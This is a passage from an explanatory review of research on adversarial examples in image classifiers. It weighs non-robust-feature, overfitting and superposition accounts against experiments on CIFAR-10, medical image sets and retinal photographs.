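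The control with randomly chosen pixels, like Yin and colleagues' filter, does not depend on another network. Much of the information in random pixels may be ordinary. Several blue pixels, for instance, suggest sky or sea, and so an aeroplane or a ship.

In all these experiments, the main test images came from the same collection as the training images, which limits what high accuracy can mean. Suppose most of the cat photographs in a collection had passed through the same image-compression software, which left a faint trace in the pixels. A perturbation towards "cat" could add that trace to a photograph of a dog. A fresh network could learn to detect the trace, and would then classify untouched test photographs of cats correctly because they have it too.

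## Perturbations that exploit the network rather than the data

Compression software leaves traces in the photographs themselves, but a perturbation could also exploit a quirk of one network that corresponds to nothing in any photograph. Nakkiran deliberately made such perturbations in 2019. Later researchers have tried to find out how often they arise unintentionally and what inside a network makes them possible.

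### Perturbations made for one network only

Nakkiran suspected that the usual method of computing a perturbation both adds real evidence for the target class and exploits irregularities that only the network under attack has. For example, a program altering a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as "aeroplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, which is real but weak evidence, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations that exploit only the irregularities.

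He trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack, and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. At each step, a program altered the pixels to reduce the sum

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

L measures how far a network's answer is from the given class, f is the attacked network, and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes the attacked network towards "aeroplane", and the second keeps the others at "dog". Adding blue would push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", which would improve the first term but worsen the second.

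Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used to compute them. With a limit of 8/255, they made the attacked network predict the target class 98.6% of the time and the new network 0.8% of the time. For ordinary perturbations of the same size, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

He also repeated the fixed-target retraining experiment, which labels every dog in CIFAR-10 as "frog", the next class on the list. The table shows how the retrained networks classified ordinary test images.

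| Perturbations in the training images | Correct class | Next class on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With non-transferring perturbations, the new network learned to associate the wrong labels with what the pictures visibly showed, and it identified the correct classes less often than guessing would. These perturbations fool the attacked network about as well as ordinary ones, but the new network learned nothing useful about the classes from them, so a pattern that fools a network isn't necessarily informative.

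In what seems a fair reply, published alongside Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all perturbations come from useful features. Their thesis was that adversarial examples will not disappear as researchers fix faults in networks, and this thesis requires only that some perturbations exploit useful features.

They also argued that ordinary perturbations must contain more than a slight leak of non-robust features. With only a slight leak, a network retrained on fixed targets would rely mostly on visible appearance, whereas theirs relied mostly on the faint patterns. But Nakkiran's retrained network relied mostly on appearance, even with ordinary perturbations. When he limited the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each pixel value, the network relied slightly more on the faint patterns, by 33.2% to 27.3%. So how much class information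 ordinary perturbations pass on depends on how one computes them.

### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran's perturbations show that network-specific faults exist, but not where they come from. He illustrated one possible origin with an artificial task that has no faint class patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and entirely black or white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel. One image in ten has the wrong label.

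Nakkiran trained a network to tell noisy black squares from noisy white ones. If black is −1 and white is +1, the noise changes a pixel by at most 0.1, so a classifier that only checks whether a picture is light or dark would withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network was trained on 10,000 squares, some of them wrongly labeled, until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, a little over one unit on the usual scale from 0 to 255, was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

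The cause is overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training images. A white square labelled "black" differs from other white squares only in its noise. To reproduce that label, the network has to memorise the noise and change its output abruptly between nearly identical images. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the images, the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels and was robust.

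One wrong label in ten is plausible, since many of ImageNet's labels turned out to be wrong. But photographs contain many faint regularities that the squares lack, so the example cannot show how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability comes from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the example as a real demonstration of something earlier theory had predicted.

### Sorting perturbations with sister networks

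Nakkiran had to add a special term to the computation to get perturbations that don't transfer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) sorted the perturbations that the ordinary method produces to check whether ones that don't transfer are rare without that term.

For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design, training images and procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged these four networks' probabilities separately for the original and perturbed images, and measured the distance between the two averages. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between the four networks' outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the new class.

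A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the sisters' answers as much as replacing the dog with a real photograph of a cat would. A score near 0 means it hardly changed them, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". The table gives the share of successful perturbations with a score below 0.10. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The middle column is for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in the network's errors.

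| Limit | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | SVHN, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

Network-specific perturbations are thus common when the limit is tight. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, but even with a cut-off of 0.01 they make up 23.1% of the successes on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Few attacks succeed at that limit, where the ordinary network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly. At 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 0.7%, and nearly all the perturbations affected the sisters too. When the program can change the image more, it apparently finds patterns that affect all the networks.

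Results from sharpness-aware training suggest that these are two separate weaknesses. This training greatly reduced the share of network-specific perturbations when perturbations were limited to a small size. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large perturbations computed from the sister networks had to be to change the attacked network's answer. The average was about 3 units per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, after both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and about 13 units after adversarial training. So adversarial training protects against the shared patterns, while sharpness-aware training mostly removes faults peculiar to one network.

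The two kinds of perturbation also behave differently when the image changes. During training, Crawford and colleagues had randomly mirrored, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures so that the network would learn to ignore such changes. They then applied the same random changes to perturbed test images. Ordinary perturbations still produced their target class in 95.1% of cases. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so in only 3.9%, and in 85.7% the network returned to the correct answer. A perturbation that stops working when the picture shifts slightly probably depends on how particular pixels happen to line up. However, the test used a limit of 16/255, at which almost no ordinary perturbations are network-specific, so it compares the two extremes.

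Crawford and colleagues also confirmed that retraining on non-transferring perturbations fails. Networks trained on them scored 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, which is about chance. With ordinary perturbations, the scores were 33.4% and 62.0%. The researchers think the two kinds of perturbation lie on a continuous spectrum, and that even Nakkiran's method may let some useful features through.

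A high score on Crawford and colleagues' measure shows that a perturbation affects networks trained in the same way. They take this as a sign that the perturbation alters predictive features of the data. The networks could instead share a fault, because they have the same design and learned from the same images. For this explanation to hold, there must be a mechanism that produces the same fault in separately trained networks.

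### Two features in overlapping directions

One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. The network can store a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. To measure how strongly the feature is present, it multiplies the list by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Features at right angles to each other don't affect each other's measurements. But a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, and ResNet-18, a standard design, scores ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of that size.

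Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features, so at least two of them overlap. Whiskers have the direction (1, 0) and wheel spokes the direction (0.6, 0.8). The network stores a bicycle, which has spokes of strength 1 and no whiskers, as (0.6, 0.8). Reading off the whiskers then gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 instead of 0, an error called interference.

The network can suppress false whisker readings by subtracting 0.7 from every whisker reading and treating negative results as zero. The bicycle's reading then becomes zero, while a cat with whiskers of strength 1 still gets 0.3. But if a perturbation strengthens the spokes from 1 to 1.5, the bicycle's whisker reading rises to 0.9, and 0.2 remains after the subtraction. This raises the score for "cat", even though the perturbation only strengthened the spokes.

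A real layer may store thousands of features. An ordinary image contains few of them, which keeps the interference small, but a perturbation can alter hundreds at once. If 400 features each overlap with whiskers by 0.1, strengthening each by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the whisker reading, twice what a clear set of whiskers would add. Such a perturbation would be a faint blend of hundreds of unrelated features and might well look like noise.

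### Toy models of interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that don't process images. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter list and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Without superposition, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends on the original features with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small, and each ε lets an attacker alter the first feature's rebuilt value by changing another feature.

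As features became rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them into each dimension, and the damage done by a perturbation 10% as long as the average input more than tripled. Elhage and colleagues note that more training data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. With the squares, by contrast, the fault came from memorising a limited training set. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice.

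Researchers discussing this result online raised several objections. One was that a network that stores more features may be easier to attack because it has more features to attack, whether or not they interfere. Another was that the measure of features per dimension is suspect because it is calculated from the size of the network's weights. In many networks, one can enlarge the weights, and so raise the measure, without changing the network's answers. A reply to the second objection was that this toy model uses the same weights for compressing and rebuilding, so enlarging them does change its output. Elhage and colleagues also have a second measure that does not depend on the size of the weights, and it gives broadly similar results.

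Another objection is that if narrow layers force features to overlap, deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of equal size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Xander Davies answered that he saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrower networks if both kinds learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons. One reply was that a narrow layer holding the same information about an image must still hold more of it per neuron. The exchange seems inconclusive because it relies on guesses about how much superposition each kind of network contains.

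Later toy experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) address some of these points. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, again varying how rare the features were. Under the attack from the original study, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. A more conventional attack showed the same trend, except that vulnerability dropped at the point where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

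The reverse experiment made models robust through adversarial training. These models stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half that in ordinary models. Many were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task whose correct answer can be calculated even after a perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network must pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. A perturbation succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the original class still has the most total evidence.

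In this model, one can derive the best perturbation for moving the network from class j to class k. It changes each input number in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and w_k and w_j are the directions from which it reads the two classes. The perturbation increases evidence for an unrelated class if that evidence's direction leans towards w_k, and decreases it if the direction leans towards w_j. The average cosine similarity between this prediction and perturbations found by the usual step-by-step method was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

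When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In another test, they kept one class at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. At least in the toy task, this answers the objection that a network with more features simply offers more to attack. The attacker could have changed this class's inputs, but doing so was no help without an overlap.

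How often perturbations transferred between separately trained networks depended on how the inputs varied. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of perturbations transferred. The figure was 98% when the inputs rose and fell together in a fixed cyclic pattern, which led the networks to nearly the same arrangement. In both cases, the sums still favoured the original class. Separately trained networks can therefore share a fault because they learned the same overlaps from the same data. Crawford and colleagues' measure would probably count these perturbations as using features of the data.

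### Interference in image classifiers

This is much harder to test on real image networks because nobody has a list of the features they store. Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem by looking only at the final layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained networks on photographs and varied the number of dimensions feeding into the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps. For instance, a perturbation that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

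The correlation was 0.89 when the network squeezed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network was too inaccurate for practical use, at 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. The effect also appeared in networks that were not deliberately restricted this way, if a strong penalty on large weights had reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used. In those networks, the correlation rose from 0.14 with 29 effective dimensions to 0.79 with six.

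Even the high correlations do not show that the attacks would have failed without the overlaps. If an attack moves the final layer away from "truck" and towards "car", arithmetic alone makes the other scores shift according to their overlaps. The correlations therefore confirm only that attacks move the layer in roughly this direction. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect other weaknesses to matter more in some networks.

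Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, and researchers treat the patterns as estimates of the layer's features. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the layers more accurately when the network was more robust, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. An ordinary image activated an average of 126 patterns in the last stage of the network, while a strongly perturbed one activated 351. That fits an attack that slightly changes many features at once, but it could equally happen because perturbed images are unlike anything the autoencoder was trained on.

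*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, points out that the ResNet18 result uses a different proxy for superposition from the toy models. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a third proxy in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly its activity is spread over an autoencoder's patterns. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. It did when the task was hard or the network was small. When the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, the number could rise while the network became more robust.

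This is evidence against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. It does not refute the mechanism, because what an attacker can exploit depends on which features overlap, which a count of features doesn't measure. For the same reason, we can't use an overall measure of superposition to determine how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from interference. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't determine this either, since nobody yet has a way to change the superposition in a real network directly and see how its robustness changes.

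### Whether the two accounts compete

The account of Ilyas and colleagues and the superposition account could both be true, because the first is about what photographs contain and the second is about how a network stores it. A network could learn a faint pattern that is actually more common in photographs of cats, and store it in a direction that overlaps with those of many other features. A perturbation towards "cat" could then add both the pattern and many unrelated features that interfere with it.

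Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts more closely. He suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. To test this, he used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 of the features 30 times as large as the other 70. At each of four levels of feature rarity, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weaker features. At two of those levels, the ordinary model kept all 100.

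Elimadi's settings made this striking match likely. They imply that a permitted perturbation was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take, so the attack could always overwhelm the weak features. The model also rebuilds its input instead of assigning classes, so none of its features is useful in the sense of predicting a label. Elimadi calls his version of the distinction an approximation. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but it doesn't show that they do so in networks trained on photographs.

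The two accounts differ on what a particular perturbation adds to a picture. If a perturbation turns "dog" into "cat" purely by interference, what it adds need not be any more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. The retraining experiments support the data account for at least some of what ordinary perturbations contain, because the new networks learned to recognise real cats.

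Gorton and Lewis say that superposition can explain this result too, because perturbations are made of "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This would require the new network to develop much the same overlaps as the old one while learning from mislabelled pictures. The new network might then respond to the blend of unrelated features as it would to whiskers, and learn to connect whiskers with "cat". Gorton and Lewis did not test this. The arrangements in Stevinson and colleagues' networks were similar enough to make it somewhat plausible, but those networks had all trained on correctly labelled images.

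The overlaps may also contain information about the classes. In Stevinson and colleagues' image networks, the direction for "cat" lay closer to the direction for "dog" than to those for less similar classes, presumably because cats and dogs look alike. A perturbation that raises the "cat" score by strengthening a dog-like feature uses an overlap in the network, but it also adds a feature that real cats tend to have.

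Both accounts seem to be right about some perturbations. Interference is a proven cause of vulnerability in toy models and a plausible one in image classifiers, but nobody has measured how much of the classifiers' vulnerability it causes. Perturbations that don't transfer between networks clearly exploit the network, and they are common among the smallest successful ones. Most experiments use larger perturbations that do transfer. Retraining is still the best evidence that these contain class information, but it tests thousands of images together. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, one can measure how much of the evidence in a single perturbed input favours the new class. Doing the same for a photograph would require knowing everything that counts as evidence for a class such as "cat".

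## Whether invisible patterns still predict when the data or the task changes

In the relabelling experiments, nearly all the test photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so a pattern could predict the class because of how the images were gathered. That is less likely if the pattern also predicts the class in images from another collection, because both collections would need the same flaw.

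Failure after a change can be hard to interpret, because the change may have hidden the pattern or broken its connection with the class. Blurring a photograph of a medicine bottle hides the small print, though the print is still excellent evidence of what is inside. If rulers appear mostly in photographs of cancerous moles and a clinic then starts to photograph every mole with a ruler, the ruler is still visible but no longer indicates cancer. A classifier that fails after this second kind of change was relying on a shortcut. Failure under blur may not reveal a shortcut, and many of the available tests use blur, noise and similar damage.

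### Superficial correlations

In 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the theory of Ilyas and colleagues was a special case of a view that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. According to that view, networks fail on changed data because they rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A perturbation is then a distribution shift chosen to cause the most errors. They cited the networks that classified ImageNet photographs from their highest frequencies alone. Those results show that ordinary pictures contain many inconspicuous correlations that a network can learn.

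Gilmer and Hendrycks also argued that adversarial training only replaces some superficial correlations with others. It makes networks more resistant to fine-grained disturbances but less resistant to broad, smooth ones. On pictures with artificial fog, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. They therefore wanted researchers to test networks on many kinds of change, not just tiny perturbations.

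Engstrom and colleagues, replying for Ilyas's team, agreed that networks should withstand a much broader set of changes. They objected mainly to the suggestion that their result was already known. They said most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a fault that better networks would not have, rather than as a sign that networks were using informative features. They added that other kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns, if they exist, would support their thesis.

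The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. A pattern can be useful in ordinary images and still be superficial, because it stops predicting when the images change. Ilyas and colleagues had tested this only mildly, on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new pictures gathered in much the same way as those in CIFAR-10. The fixed-target network kept its accuracy on them.

### Five sets of medical images

In April 2026, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The datasets contain images of tissue under a microscope (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), cross-sections of the retina (OctMNIST), slices from CT scans (OrganSMNIST) and ultrasound images (BreastMNIST).

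For each set, they trained three networks of the same design. The first learned from the original images and could use any feature. The second was adversarially trained, so it had to rely mainly on robust features. The third learned only from perturbed scans relabelled with random target classes. Perturbations were limited to 4/255. All scores are balanced accuracies.

On unaltered test images, the network trained on mislabelled scans scored 59.24% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%). It also scored well above chance on the other three sets. Mouton and colleagues conclude that it must have used non-robust features alone. This is a little too strong, because Goh showed on CIFAR-10 that random targets let some faint visible evidence leak through. Mouton and colleagues did not run the stricter version with fixed targets. A leak of the size Goh measured would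 still leave most of the PathMNIST result unexplained, but his figure was only a lower bound.

They then tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains altered copies of the same test images. The alterations include noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in contrast. The scores below are averages over all the alterations.

| | Chance | All features, unaltered | All features, corrupted | Mainly robust, unaltered | Mainly robust, corrupted |
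|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 11% | 88.55% | 24.89% | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 25% | 82.90% | 27.72% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Corrupting the retinal scans lowered the ordinary network's score almost to chance, while the adversarially trained network lost about 12 points. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered scores on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. On most datasets, it raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The networks trained on mislabelled scans generally lost as much to corruption as the ordinary networks did, and scored only slightly above chance on the corrupted images.

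The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the adversarially trained network was not the best under corruption and the network trained on mislabelled X-rays still performed strongly. Mouton and colleagues do not explain this. Pneumonia often shows as broad cloudiness in the lung, so one possible explanation is that the perturbations imitated it by brightening a large area very slightly. Blur would hardly affect such a pattern. But the pattern would be a faint version of something doctors can see, so the result may not be evidence that invisible patterns survive corruption.

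The results on the other sets show that the non-robust features were fragile, but not that they were shortcuts. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to pixel values, so unsurprisingly it helps against noise and compression. The ordinary networks had no such training, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training them on corrupted images might narrow the gap. They also list the artificial corruptions and the low resolution as limitations. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, far too small to show the detail that a pathologist uses. The main results held when they repeated the tests on unaltered images with networks trained at a limit of 8/255.

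A more informative experiment would train a network only on non-robust features and test it on scans from another hospital. The skin-lesion contests used images from new clinics, and most algorithms did worse on them, but nobody separated robust from non-robust features. Many of the shortcuts that networks learn from hospital data would also fail in such a test. Mouton and colleagues recommend independently sourced images for future work. In the meantime, they would avoid non-robust features where users expect the images to change or need to understand the network's answers, and keep them where accuracy on familiar images matters most.

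### What robustness costs on photographs

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable. Besides their proof for images with thousands of faint pixels, they reported how the loss depends on the amount of training data. When a network had few handwritten digits to learn from, adversarial training improved its accuracy on unperturbed digits. The benefit shrank as they added training images, and with the full set adversarial training lowered accuracy. One would expect this if faint patterns predict the class but take many examples to learn, because a network with little data would then lose nothing by ignoring them.

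*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared each of 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench ranking with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, or of a related design if no score had been published for the same one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the adversarially trained networks lost, on average, on unperturbed photographs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

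| Photographs and limit used in training | Same or related design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Of the newest networks in this comparison, which date from 2024, the most robust classified 78.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and 62.1% of perturbed ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial training still makes models that link pictures with text significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy hard to handle and cites the explanations that Tsipras and Ilyas gave years earlier.

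Part of these gaps may come from the difficulty of adversarial training rather than from the loss of patterns people cannot see. A network trained this way may fail to learn visible evidence that a better method would find. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4% under the same limit on perturbations. At least part of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable. In two cases, a robust network scored about 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

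The gaps could also be too small. About a quarter of the robust networks for the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 were trained on extra data, which probably raised their scores. An adversarially trained network may also use robust patterns that mean nothing to people, as Carter and colleagues found with small parts of images. So the trade-off fits the claim that non-robust features carry class information, but it doesn't measure how much.

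### Robust features that fail and inconspicuous ones that survive

In photographs, whether robust features are more reliable when the data change depends on the change. The corruption results suggest that they are, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on the background, which is large, visible and often a shortcut.

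They tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on pictures in which other researchers had cut out the object and pasted it onto a new background. The background came either from another picture of the same class, so a fish might still appear in water, or from a picture chosen at random. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.7% lower, in relative terms, with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it was 18.9% lower. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's total length depended more on backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. The effect was weaker when the limit applied to each pixel value, with only five of ten networks showing it.

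Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a network recognises a fish only by its body. An attacker whose change to the image has a fixed total length can apply all of it to the body. If the network also uses the water, the attacker has to divide that length between body and water, so each changes less. Adversarial training therefore favours networks that use the water, even if the water is weaker evidence. If the limit is instead on how much each pixel can change, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount and doesn't have to divide anything. Under this limit, the network gains from using the background only if the background's signal is strong compared with the object's.

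This reliance matters when the background changes. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with the objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on these pictures than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, both kinds of network lost about the same share. So the large gains that Mouton and colleagues found on corrupted medical images did not appear on these photographs.

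Inconspicuous patterns can also still predict the class after some changes to the data. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies from which a trained network could recognise a class. They filtered pictures to keep only about 5% of the frequencies, tried many combinations, and chose the one that worked best for each class. For some classes, the network recognised many test pictures from these frequencies alone. A person inspecting the original pictures would not easily notice that so few frequencies were enough.

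A network could rely on these frequencies and still classify changed images accurately, as long as the changes left most of the texture intact. The same reliance reduced accuracy on drawings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of the same objects. Wang and colleagues call the patterns shortcuts because they are easy to learn and sufficient for a high score. This is a broader use of the word than usual, and it could include a leopard's spots, even though they are a real feature of the animal. A network that relied on the spots would fail on a pencil sketch of a leopard without them, but that failure would not make the spots bad evidence in photographs. Most of the patterns correspond to textures, many of which people can see well. The study therefore shows that evidence people overlook can still predict the class when the data changes, but it does not show this for perturbations that look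 meaningless.

### Learning without labels

Researchers can also keep the same photographs and change how a network learns from them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods. They suspect that non-robust features help under only one. That would make these features resemble a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that networks associate it with a label.

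Li and colleagues compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from the pictures alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to a picture. They then used labels to train a linear classifier on each network's outputs and tested it on ordinary photographs.

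Li and colleagues made their training pictures by rebuilding CIFAR-10 photographs, much as Ilyas and colleagues had. They used an adversarially trained network's features for a robust set and an ordinary network's features for a non-robust set. They divided each training method's score by the score it achieved when trained on the original photographs. The lowest result among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. For a method that normally reaches 80% accuracy, this would mean about 63% and 25%. Ilyas and colleagues, who used only supervised training, had found the two kinds of image about equally useful.

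But the comparison was uneven. Li and colleagues set no limit on the changes to the robust pictures, so a ship labelled "dog" could come to look like a dog. In the non-robust pictures, they limited the changes to a total length of 0.5, so the ship still looked like a ship with a faint pattern added. When a network learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of such a picture, its score depends almost entirely on how well it reconstructs the ship. It could therefore miss the pattern even if the pattern were excellent evidence for "dog".

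A further experiment largely avoids this problem by starting from random noise, which contains no ship that could interfere with a new network's training. Li and colleagues computed faint patterns that made a contrastively trained network respond to the noise much as it would to a particular photograph, then gave the noise that photograph's label. A supervised network trained on these labeled images classified only 18.7% of the test photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing. This is better evidence that what a network can learn from a pattern depends on the training method.

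A new contrastive network, however, reached 60.0% after training on the same noise-like images. Those images must have contained much information about the real classes that the supervised network failed to use. When the patterns were added to photographs instead of noise, the contrastive network scored 41.8% and the supervised one 22.2%. Failure to learn from a pattern with one training method is therefore poor evidence that the pattern is uninformative.

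Li and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred well between three designs of supervised network but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. The poor transfer seems to come partly from the details of the attack. A perturbation computed to disrupt contrastive learning lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but when the attack was reduced to its simplest form, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between training methods is not absolute.

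Li and colleagues' results also weaken the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on the robust set makes a network fairly robust. With a stronger attack and a limit of 4/255, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 12.4% after supervised training and almost zero after contrastive learning. They conclude that the training data are not the only source of vulnerability, which Ilyas and colleagues had also said in 2019.

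Ilyas and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) treats the findings as a challenge to their theory and suggests that non-robust features may not carry over from one kind of learning to another. That would limit the theory without refuting it, because the comparison with a backdoor fails in one important respect. A planted mark predicts the label only in tampered pictures, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from tampered pictures and then recognised the classes in untouched ones.

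## Medical networks that read what clinicians cannot see

Networks can predict some facts about patients from medical images in which specialists cannot see those facts. The images are unaltered, so there is no added perturbation that might be unrelated to the real class. The labels come from patients' records rather than from anyone's reading of the images, so the images must contain the information that the networks use to predict them. That information may come from the patient's body or from the way a hospital took, processed or collected the images.

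### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict things nobody had thought the images showed, including the patient's sex. The patients came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

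On new patients from each source, the network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.50. It also estimated the age of UK Biobank patients to within 3.3 years on average, while always guessing the average age would be off by 7.1 years.

A shortcut seems unlikely, because it would require the clinics to have photographed men and women differently, and UK Biobank used the same model of camera for everyone. But both groups of test patients came from sources that had also supplied training images, so the result doesn't show how well the network would do on images from other sources.

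Later scores were lower. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs with software that requires no programming. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached only 0.80 with photographs of a mixed group of hospital patients. Eye disease may have obscured the signal in some of the photographs.

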